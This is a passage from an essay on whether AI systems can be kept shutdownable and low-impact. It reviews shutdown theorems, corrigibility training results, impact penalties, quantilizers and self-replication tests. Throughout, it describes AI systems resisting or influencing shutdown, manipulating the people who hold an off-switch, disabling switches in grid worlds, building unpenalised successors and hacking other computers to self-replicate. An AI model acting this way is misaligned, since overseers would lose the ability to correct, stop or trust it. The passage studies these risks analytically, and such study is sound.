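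The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the shutdown button. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. But if it treats being shut down tomorrow as equivalent to finding nothing tomorrow and then being shut down, it will also give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find the 101.

The first theorem applies only to agents that don't mind interfering with the button in itself, so developers might try training an agent to mind. Thornley doubts that this could give real assurance. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, and nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it had learned the general rule. Or it might learn the rule but give it too little weight, and still interfere when it had an unusually good opportunity.

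Thorstad thinks the first theorem leaves out an important fact, that people who want an agent to shut down will usually ask it to. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. A shutdown request can likewise lead an agent to believe that continuing would have bad results, and an agent that cares about human wishes will also dislike disobeying. Thorstad argues that getting from the theorem to a catastrophe requires assuming an agent so unconcerned with people that it ignores an emphatic warning.

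He also doubts that training generalises as badly as pessimists fear. Replying to Krakovna and Kramár's argument about new situations, he says that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This reasoning is fair for familiar concepts such as theft, but weaker for interference with a shutdown button, which can take many forms, including some that look like ordinary work. A self-improving system would also keep finding options that neither it nor its trainers had seen before.

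### No preference about how long it runs

The second theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping that assumption. People's preferences often violate it. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music will probably still be unable to choose if the law firm adds £100 to its offer, whereas the £100 would decide the matter if she were exactly indifferent.

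Thornley wants agents that have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length. A trajectory is the whole sequence of what the agent does and what happens to it. The agent would prefer five facts to four if both trajectories were short, or if both were long, but it would have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one.

Suppose an agent will collect four coins in a short life or ten in a long one, and each is equally likely. It can spend one coin to tamper with its off button, which makes the long life 90% likely. An ordinary agent compares averages, so it pays, because it expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 coins if it does and seven if it doesn't. An agent that only compares lives of the same length leaves the button alone, because paying would give it three coins instead of four in a short life and nine instead of ten in a long one.

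Nobody can simply write such preferences into a neural network, so the researchers train for a visible sign of them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delayed the end of the game. Their reward function pays less for a trajectory length that the agent has already chosen often, so the agent does best by varying the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can within each. They measured the randomness as

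neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) log₂ Pr(length)

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1 for neutrality, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. The agents learned to score well on both neutrality and coin collecting.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, took the method to larger networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then put the language models in a new kind of situation, where the models could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

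| | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after | Llama, before training | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row is more important for safety, although the second looks much better. A model that influenced its shutdown with a probability of 0.30 on each of ten independent occasions would have about a 97% chance of doing so at least once. The training clearly carried over to a situation the models had not encountered, which is encouraging, but the remaining failure rate is far too high for a long-term guarantee.

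Thorstad objects that the agents' safety comes with poor performance. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and so ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a hundred, an ordinary agent delays the end and collects a hundred. A neutral agent does so only half the time and averages about fifty. The measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best play for a game of the same length. This omission affects how to interpret another of Cullen and colleagues' results, that the trained network agents were 11% to 18% more useful than ordinary ones on new grids.

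Thorstad says Cullen and colleagues know about this gap. How much the gap matters depends on the system's job. A system that answers questions loses little if it gives no weight to how long it runs, but one that manages a forest for a century has to give weight to the later decades.

Thornley also notes that his notion of shutdownability, unlike corrigibility, doesn't require an agent to keep the property as it modifies itself or creates other agents. Whether the agent would keep it anyway seems to depend on what counts as the end of a trajectory. If the trajectory ends when the original machine shuts down, a successor that keeps running doesn't make the trajectory longer, and the agent could prefer to leave one behind. If the trajectory ends only when every successor has stopped, the agent doesn't prefer its successors to last longer, but it still has no reason to spend coins on giving them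 an off-switch, which resembles the flaw in utility indifference. Further training could also weaken the property, as it weakened refusals in the agents that Shao and colleagues studied.

### Wanting to stop, or not minding

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) goes further and proposes giving a system the final goal of being shut down. If such a system became able to escape control, it would press its own shutdown button, so the goal would work as a tripwire. One worry, which Soares and colleagues raised about large rewards for shutdown, is that the system would manipulate or threaten people to get them to switch it off. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious. But the tripwire stops only the system that reaches the button, and the goal gives that system no clear reason to stop any machinery it leaves behind.

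Aran Nayebi addresses successors directly in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). His agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off-switch within their reach, tell the truth, limit side effects, and do its task. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss on obedience, so this agent would give up the one point of work to make its machinery obey the stop signal. Nayebi proves that the agent behaves corrigibly in a version of the off-switch game. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, and for these he proves a limit on the chance of failure.

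The theorem assumes that training instils each objective accurately and that the agent pursues them almost perfectly. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in meeting these assumptions. Ranking the objectives strictly might also bring back the problem of a system that checks its switch forever. Nayebi shows that if an outsider can alter the agent arbitrarily, no general method can decide whether it will stay corrigible, although people can check this over a limited period. Among these designs, his comes closest to meeting the requirement about successors, but only for changes that the agent itself chooses while its objectives are intact.

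Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, wants to remove the wish to survive altogether. Mao takes as a model the suicidal state of mind, stripped of its suffering, and stresses that the paper doesn't endorse suicide. Formally, take two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, that differ only in whether the system is running. The system is existentially indifferent if

U(*s*) − U(*s′*) = G(*s*) − G(*s′*)

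where U is its utility and G measures how well its final goal is going. Its own existence then counts only for what it adds to the goal.

Omohundro's chess robot already meets this definition, since it valued survival only as a way to win games. Mao accepts that an existentially indifferent system may judge that it serves the goal better than a replacement would, and act on that. To block this reasoning, Mao adds a second rule that keeps the system from treating its own existence as a variable in its plans. The proposal depends mostly on this second rule, which is hard to reconcile with self-improvement because a system planning its successor has to compare futures in which it continues with futures in which something replaces it.

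Mao scores 600 texts from six models for signs of indifference to ending, and reports that fine-tuning on 500 artificial examples shifted all five measures in the expected direction. The paper does not test whether the fine-tuned model resists shutdown less. Mao also warns that a system might learn to write calmly about its own end while keeping a hidden preference for continuing, and text scores can't rule that out.

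Still, Mao makes a reasonable point about today's models. If they resist shutdown mainly because they imitate human writing, different training data might remove the habit. Changing the data would be less effective against a system that worked out for itself that survival is useful.

### Who holds the switch?

Even a system that cares about people might try to control the few who can switch it off. Clark develops this worry in *The Veto Variable*, which analyses incentives and doesn't propose a design. A goal of promoting human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but a system with that goal could still quietly make sure that nobody uses the override. People could then live well and keep their formal authority over the system without being able to exercise it.

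Suppose a system aims to maximise the total welfare of eight billion people, and 800 of them can switch it off. Even if manipulating those 800 destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one ten-millionth. If the risk of an override lowers expected total welfare by more than that, the system does better by manipulating them. In Clark's simplest case, manipulation stops being worthwhile only when the share of people who hold the override is at least as large as the share of the goal that the system would recover by manipulating them. If the system could recover 1%, at least 80 million people would have to hold the override.

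Clark admits that this case depends on setting the most the goal could achieve equal to the population's total welfare, an assumption he gives no evidence for. It also assumes that the system simply adds up welfare, that only the overseers are harmed, and that the system places no value on being corrected. If 80 million people held switches and each pressed theirs by mistake once in a million years, the system would shut down about 80 times a year, unless a shutdown required a vote.

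The assumption about correction is the easiest to attack. A system that expects its overseers, however few, to catch its mistakes loses something by controlling them. This is the incentive in the off-switch game, and Clark agrees that a system unsure of its goal would defer under the right conditions. He also observes that his argument applies only to agents that can rank all their outcomes, which excludes agents with Thornley's incomplete preferences.

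### Harm that no goal aims at

All these methods concern what a system would do about its own shutdown. If harm arises through selection among the system's parts, as in Ellen's argument, the system might have no goal of staying on and still be poisoning a river. An off-switch that the system accepts is useful here because people can use it before they find the cause. If coolant production keeps rising and nobody can say why, they can stop the system and then investigate.

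People have to notice the harm, though. In the off-switch game, deferring is worth 3.6 only because the human knows whether the action is worth +6 or −8. If the action involves a slow poison that neither she nor the robot knows about, she will approve the action, and the robot will learn nothing from her approval.

Thornley's requirements may even make it harder to prevent harm. An agent that must not try to cause the pressing of its shutdown button might have to keep quiet after discovering that its waste was killing people, if it expected a warning to lead to shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement from his version of the problem because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Without the requirement, however, it is harder to tell an honest warning from manipulation.

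A large system also has to stop in thousands of places. Suppose it copies the settings of whichever plants have run longest without a break, and people hold regular shutdown drills. A plant with a faulty receiver misses the drills, so it records a longer run and has its settings copied. After enough rounds, many plants might ignore the signal, even though the central program would obey it instantly. A corrigible system would look for the faulty receivers and repair them, and so would the uncertain robot while it valued human judgement, but a utility-indifferent system would not spend resources on the search.

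Failing to switch off a few machines could matter if they can reproduce. If one in 10,000 of a million machines kept running, 100 would be left, and if their number doubled every year, there would be a million again in less than 14 years. A hundred scattered machines probably couldn't run a chip industry, so this is a danger only if the survivors include everything needed to make more of themselves and nobody stops them by hand.

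The meaning of "off" isn't always clear, either. Soares and colleagues ask what a system should do if the shutdown signal comes while it is putting up a building. Stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could keep parts of the system active for days. For a system with its own mines, dams and chemical works, a safe shutdown might take years, and the pumps and controllers that had to stay on would keep wearing out and need replacing.

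## Can a system be made to limit its effects on its surroundings?

An off-switch helps only after someone notices the harm. Impact measures are meant to work earlier, by giving a system an incentive to leave its surroundings roughly as they were, including parts that nobody thought to protect. For example, the designer of a cooling plant would not have to list the fish, the reeds and the drinking water, because killing the fish would count as a large change even if they weren't listed.

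Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the idea as

U = *u* − μ*R*

where *u* scores the task, *R* measures the system's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so that a system can't make up for an enormous impact by doing its task enormously well.

### The world without the machine

Everything a system does changes the future, if only by moving some atoms, so *R* has to ignore trivial differences. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world where the system is running with the world where it never switched on. To make the second world a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

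They would describe both worlds with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of values. The quantities don't need to matter in themselves, because there are so many that the system could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them.

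People would not have to measure all this, because the system would estimate *R* itself. But then *R* covers only effects the system can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein want this for chaotic effects. In their example, a system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election, and the choice of apricots over biscuits changes the result. They count this as low impact because nobody could have predicted it. A slow poison would also count as low impact if the system could not predict its effects.

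### Compared with what?

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides an impact measure into a *baseline* (the state of the world that the system uses for comparison) and a way of measuring distance from that baseline. The paper uses small grid worlds to show how a poor choice of either can give a robot bad incentives.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
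|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The robot takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person can't eat it |
| The world if the robot had never acted | The robot rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the robot did nothing at this one step | The robot puts a vase on the belt, and the penalty misses the break because it comes later |

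In the first case, the robot interferes because eating the sushi is an irreversible change, even though the robot didn't cause it. The second case is called *offsetting*. The vase would have broken without the robot, so breaking it returns the world to the baseline. A medical system with the same baseline might cure a patient and then let the disease return.

The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, removes both incentives, and the robot can handle many delayed effects by predicting what would follow from acting and from doing nothing. However, it sets no penalty for outcomes that would happen by default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driving system does nothing, so the penalty doesn't discourage the system from spilling coffee inside. A system that already ran leaking chip plants would have a similar problem. The plants would go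 on leaking if it did nothing at a given moment, so it would incur no penalty for leaving them alone, and repairing them might even count as an impact.

The simplest way to measure distance from the baseline is by how hard it would be to return to it. But a robot that has broken one vase can never return, so it receives the maximum penalty, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all possible states. If the robot could have reached 900 of 1,000 states by doing nothing, and an action cuts this to 810, the penalty is 0.09. Each further broken vase rules out more states and adds to the penalty. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, or a million pairs for only 1,000 states, so it becomes impractical outside toy examples.

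### One step in a small room

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the designer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. The agent pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty(*a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(*a*) is the best score the agent could get on extra goal *i* if it took action *a* now. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of its scores after doing nothing, multiplies it by a strength λ, and subtracts the result from its task reward.

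In a simple example, a robot moves around a three-by-three grid with a crate in the middle square. The robot starts in the square above the crate and can push it but can't pull it. Its score on each extra goal is 0.9 to the power of the number of moves it still needs, or 0 if the goal has become impossible.

| Extra goal | After doing nothing | After pushing the crate down | After stepping right |
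|---|---|---|---|
| Crate against the top wall | 0.59 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Crate against the bottom wall | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Robot in the top-right corner | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Total change | | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The robot can't get underneath the crate to push it back up, so the push leaves it permanently unable to achieve the first goal. The penalty for the push is three times the penalty for a step to the right. After dividing by 2.39 and multiplying by 0.67, the default penalty strength in *Conservative Agency*, the penalties are 0.22 for the push and 0.07 for the step.

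If the robot's task is to reach the bottom-right corner, both routes take three moves. The penalties for the whole trip total 0.28 with the push and 0.21 without it, so the robot goes round the crate, even though it has no goal of leaving the crate alone.

Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and in their own crate test five were enough. They think this works because the abilities that serve one goal usually serve many others, probably including the goal the designers meant to specify.

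### A penalty on power

Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses, even though people rarely mind a robot becoming more able to do what they want, because a penalty on losses alone would not deter a robot from preventing its own shutdown. Suppose someone is about to switch off the robot in the small room, and the robot can block the switch. If it does nothing, it can reach none of the extra goals and scores 0 on all three. If it blocks the switch and stays where it is, it keeps scores of 0.59, 0.90 and 0.90. That is a change of 2.39, about three times the change from pushing the crate, but all of it is gain, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

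The penalty also gives an agent a reason not to strip other regions for resources, which the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model does. More energy or computing power would help with nearly every extra goal, and so would raise the penalty. Instrumental convergence makes survival and resources attractive because they help with most goals, and the penalty discourages seeking them for the same reason.

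In Turner and colleagues' tests, the full method, which penalised gains as well as losses, gave the best outcome in all five grid worlds, including one where the robot could disable its off-switch. When only losses were penalised, the robot disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar difference when they used a baseline in which the agent had never acted, but they warn that penalising gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want.

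The successful robot had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch at the usual penalty strength. Shutdown was two steps away, so a robot that waited could still disable the switch at the next step, and waiting seemed to leave its options almost unchanged. With an extra goal that gives one point for every step the robot stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch should have been 250 points but was only one.

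It helps if the agent looks further ahead, but it will still give distant effects little weight if it discounts the future. At a discount of 0.4% per step, an effect that begins 1,000 steps from now gets less than 2% of its full weight. If each step is a day, 1,000 steps is less than three years.

### Living cells

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turns the Game of Life into a video game to test such methods in a larger world. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. An agent in SafeLife earns points by building or removing certain patterns. The fragile green patterns nearby do not affect its score, and they represent everything the designer forgot to specify.

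In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single extra goal. They let an agent wander at random, trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and made that number the goal. They then compared an agent trained with the penalty to one trained the same way without it.

| Task | Damage to green cells, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
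|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced damage in every task. In two of them the agent also earned more reward, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. But even in the best result, more than a quarter of the damage remained.

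A cruder penalty on every change from the starting position protected the green cells better in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned none.

Four or eight extra goals worked worse than one. This remains unexplained, since more goals should give a fuller picture of what the agent might destroy. With a strong enough penalty, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues also warn that the agent can do serious damage while it is still training, and that its scores on the extra goals may not reflect effects far from it. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), a later study that also used SafeLife, describes the difficulty of defining one measure of side effects that works in many settings.

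### Other models as overseers

A language-model agent can't easily calculate how well it could pursue a list of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the goals with other models acting as overseers. Each overseer scores every available action, and the penalty adds up how far an action's scores differ from those of a cautious default action.

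The strength of the penalty, λ, adjusts automatically to meet a target rate of violations. With a target of 5% and the step size that Overman and Bayati used, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen steps without a violation cancel one violation, so violations settle at about one step in 20.

The test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often do better by lying, stealing or hurting people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. The table shows averages from ten 100-step runs of one game.

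| Target for avoidable violations | Actual violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent earned about as much as it did without a limit and committed about 40% fewer violations. In a second test, on software tasks, the method also kept the rate of harmful outcomes close to its target.

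In the game, though, other calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided what counted as a violation, and the default action was the one with the fewest violations. The method therefore needs a person or model that already recognises the harm. It also learns from violations after they happen. Even with a target of zero, its guarantee would allow up to 11 full violations if the penalty, λ, started at 0 and became strong enough only when it reached 1. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

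The new penalty also loses an advantage of attainable utility preservation, which discourages an agent from gaining power because power changes its scores on nearly every extra goal. Under the new penalty, if an agent quietly buys more computing power, overseers that look for dishonesty or unfairness may score that the same as the default.

### Choosing at random from the good options

Another way to limit a system's effects is to stop it from searching too hard for the best action. In 2016 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, described such an agent, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash. The most profitable plan might well involve a crash, but most plans that make a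 good profit would not.

A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take, and how often people take each one. It ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it discards 99% of ordinary behaviour and spreads the probability over what remains, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an action the quantilizer picks has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

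The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, but it weakens as the quantilizer makes more choices. The next table is for independent choices, each with the highest risk the bound allows.

| Number of choices | Chance of disaster, ordinary behaviour | Chance of disaster, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| One a day for 500 years | 17% | almost 100% |

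To keep the total risk below 1% over 500 years of daily choices, ordinary behaviour would need a risk of less than about one in 1.8 billion per choice, a level of safety few human activities reach.

The risk increases more for disasters that need several unusual actions in a row. If a disaster takes three actions, each with a one-in-1,000 chance in ordinary behaviour, they occur together one time in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately could raise each chance to one in ten, which makes the disaster a million times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once would avoid this, but that would require knowing how often people follow each complete plan.

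The limit also applies to benefits. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will solve it at most once in 10,000. It suits tasks that people already sometimes do well. Nobody has run a self-sufficient chip industry, so there is no ordinary behaviour for it to choose from.

### A limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper argues that this problem will affect every general-purpose system, because developers can't write down exactly what they want, and training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies the written objective.

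The gap matters when the very highest scores come mostly from errors in the measure. More optimisation then eventually stops helping and can do harm, whereas it keeps helping if those scores come mostly from real quality. Maier and colleagues base this on mathematical results for particular kinds of probability distribution, and they think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose systems.

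For example, a system might generate cooling designs and build the one with the highest output. Perhaps one design in 5,000 gets the top score by releasing a poison that nobody measures. If the system compares 50 designs, the chance that it builds a poisonous one is about 1%, and if it compares 5,000, the chance is 63%. Anyone who knew the proportion of poisonous designs could set a safe limit on how many the system compares. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know this proportion in advance, because calculating it would require the complete description of human wishes that was already missing.

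They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model so that it can't improve beyond a certain point. Developers can apply these limits without defining harm. The argument supports caution, but if we can't locate the breaking point, we can't tell whether a given limit lies below it. Limiting each model might also achieve little if people run many of them. A thousand systems that each compared 50 designs would examine 50,000 between them, and if people built the overall winner, it would almost certainly be poisonous.

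Maier and colleagues expect strong optimisation to favour systems that resist such limits, because a control that restricts a system also rules out some high-scoring behaviour. They name automated AI research as one way this could lead to a loss of control. This part of their argument is uncertain because it relies on instrumental convergence, and it is not clear how strong that pressure is in trained systems.

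### Would the limit survive an upgrade?

An attainable-utility penalty would conflict with self-improvement. A useful upgrade makes a system better at nearly everything, so the penalty would apply to the upgrade much as it does to blocking the off-switch. Designers could set the penalty high enough to prevent self-improvement, or they could exempt approved upgrades and check those another way.

An upgrade also changes the penalty on the system's other actions. If the robot in the small room learned to pull crates, pushing one against the wall would no longer be permanent and would carry a much smaller penalty. A system that could restock a river might likewise receive only a small penalty for killing the fish, even though the people who depended on them might not survive until they were replaced. The penalty measures the system's options, which become a worse guide to what people can endure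 as the system becomes more capable.

The system could also do harm through a second machine. The penalty depends on what the first system can achieve, so that system might build another that has no penalty and that it doesn't control. If the second machine kept the first one's abilities close to what they would have been anyway, the penalty would stay low while the second machine acted without restriction. A successor is such a machine unless the designers count its actions as the system's own. They would have to extend the penalty to everything the system builds, and to whatever those machines build in turn.

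A quantilizer's limits can weaken over successive generations if developers train each system on the behaviour of the last, because the previous generation's choices then count as ordinary behaviour. With *q* = 0.01, each generation can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so an action that began at one in a million could reach one in 10,000 in the first generation, one in 100 in the second, and certainty in the third. To keep the original bound, developers would have to start every generation from the same human behaviour, which would also prevent improvements from building up.

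None of these methods handles effects that nobody foresees, although they were originally attractive because they might protect things that nobody had listed. Billions of background quantities or a random set of goals can replace a list of everything valuable, but the system still has to predict how its actions will affect them. A system designing refrigerants in the 1930s could have included ground-level ultraviolet light among its quantities and still predicted no change in it.

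Selection among the system's parts makes its effects harder to predict. When the system copies the settings of its most reliable plants, it can estimate the effect of copying them and apply the penalty only if its model connects those settings with the extra heat or poison they release.

Measurements could fill part of this gap. Ecologists often compare a site near a new factory with a similar site that the factory can't affect. A difference between the two can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause. Similarly, people could require a system to leave some rivers alone and to stop expanding whenever other rivers began to differ from those. They would still have to choose what to measure, and the comparison would miss any harm that reached all the rivers at once, such as harm from a gas released into the atmosphere.

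## Would it be enough to keep AI systems dependent on people?

Researchers designed impact penalties, off-switches and safety proofs to control systems that already have dangerous abilities. People could instead decline to build such systems. Defenders of substrate-needs convergence think no method can control a self-sufficient system, so they want a permanent ban on building one. Others would allow more, but would slow self-improvement, keep people in charge of it, or build only systems that don't act on their own.

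### Copies on other people's computers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether advanced models could copy themselves to other computers. Its RepliBench tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

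AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in the real world. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. A real attempt would also require many steps without anyone noticing. If it took eleven steps, each with a 60% chance of success and no retries, it would succeed about 0.4% of the time. An agent could retry, though each failure might alert someone. AISI uses the tests mainly to rule out danger, because a model that can't do every task probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail.

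*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which Palisade Research published in May 2026, tested whether an agent could break into another computer, copy a model's weights there and start a working copy, which would then repeat the process on the next computer. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Because Claude and GPT can't read their own weights, the test measured how well they could spread an open model, Qwen, rather than themselves.

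The agents were following instructions. Palisade had told them which computers to attack and had left weaknesses in each one. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks a company would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network each time the model spread.

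In Palisade's simulator, one agent produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of computers as weak as those in the test. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), spread lasts if new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones. At Palisade's rate, defenders would have to remove half of all copies every 53 minutes to keep the number level.

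In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not yet operate alone for long periods or reliably complete key steps of replication. That was before Palisade's test and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, so the judgement may already be too optimistic.

However, a copy that has escaped its owner still depends on people, because it runs on a computer that somebody else bought, powers and repairs. The most independent agent that *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes earns its own money, rents its own computers and updates its own code, but people still maintain those computers. The developers of such an agent could no longer switch it off. People could still cut the power to its computers, though the same computers might also be running hospitals and banks.

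### Mines, chip plants and power stations

A self-sufficient system would have to run its own mines, chip plants and power stations, as well as the factories that make equipment for them. For example, the most advanced chips require printing machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make, using parts from thousands of suppliers.

In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen expects workers to do a great deal of tinkering and then gradually hand the work over to the machines. He rejects the story in which an AI system finds the last missing piece of intelligence and immediately takes over the world.

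He also reports an argument by Igor Krawczuk that companies might never replace people completely, because fully automated supply chains would cost too much to build and run. A company can lay off workers in a downturn, but it can't as easily recover what it spent on machines. People also cope well with unusual problems, and they feed and heal themselves without the company's help. Krawczuk therefore expects companies to keep people wherever they need resilience, but to use AI to monitor and direct them and to reduce their skills and bargaining power.

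This is a good reason to doubt that profit alone would produce a self-sufficient system soon. It is a weaker reason over 500 years, because robots may become much cheaper. A government might also pay extra for factories that could keep running through a war or an epidemic. And the whole chain could end up running without people, even though nobody planned it, if each of a thousand companies found it profitable to automate its own step. Krawczuk would presumably answer that some steps will never be profitable to automate.

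### What dependence protects

The argument for substrate-needs convergence doesn't apply while people still do some essential part of the work. Dependence on people also changes what selection favours. If a plant needs a human crew, a setting that makes the air inside unbreathable will stop the plant, so the system won't copy that setting. But factories run by people have still poisoned their workers slowly and harmed people downstream. A poison that takes twenty years to act might not stop a plant that can hire new workers, and one that harms only people downstream wouldn't stop it at all.

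Depending on people limits how an AI system can pursue its goals, but it doesn't change those goals. Instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation, can still occur in a system that isn't self-sufficient. A system that needs electricity has a reason to keep the power station's staff alive and working, but no reason to obey them. It could pay, persuade or threaten them instead. It also has a reason to become less dependent, since anyone it needs could stop it.

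How quickly people could stop an AI system depends on what they withhold. A data centre cut off from mains electricity stops when its batteries and generator fuel run out. Refusing to supply new chips would take much longer. If 10% of the chips failed each year, half would still be running after six and a half years, which would give the system plenty of time to look for another supplier.

### Answering without acting

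In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and colleagues instead proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world but have no goals of its own and no means of acting. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Asked about a cooling plan, it might estimate a 3% chance that the warm water would kill the river's fish. It could also monitor an ordinary AI agent and block any action whose estimated chance of harm was above a set limit.

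If Bengio and colleagues can build the Scientist AI, Omohundro's argument would not apply to it, because being switched off would not frustrate any goal. But selection can act on systems that have no goals. The Scientist AI would avoid that problem only because it wouldn't maintain or build anything. People who kept copying its most productive factory designs could still spread a harmful one.

It might also be hard to keep such a system from becoming part of an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action that would most increase chip production, and then carry out the answers. The 2025 paper describes a research plan rather than a finished system, and Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, that June to pursue it.

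### Red lines and speed limits

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This also covered an AI system building a new system of similar or greater ability.

This line allows a lot of self-improvement. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, but people supervised the work, so the company could say that it had stayed within the line. It is harder to say the same about copying, because the Beijing statement concerns what systems are able to do. Palisade's agents had orders to replicate, but the same ability would work without orders. The statement also did not bind any company or government.

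On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter would not itself restrict anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

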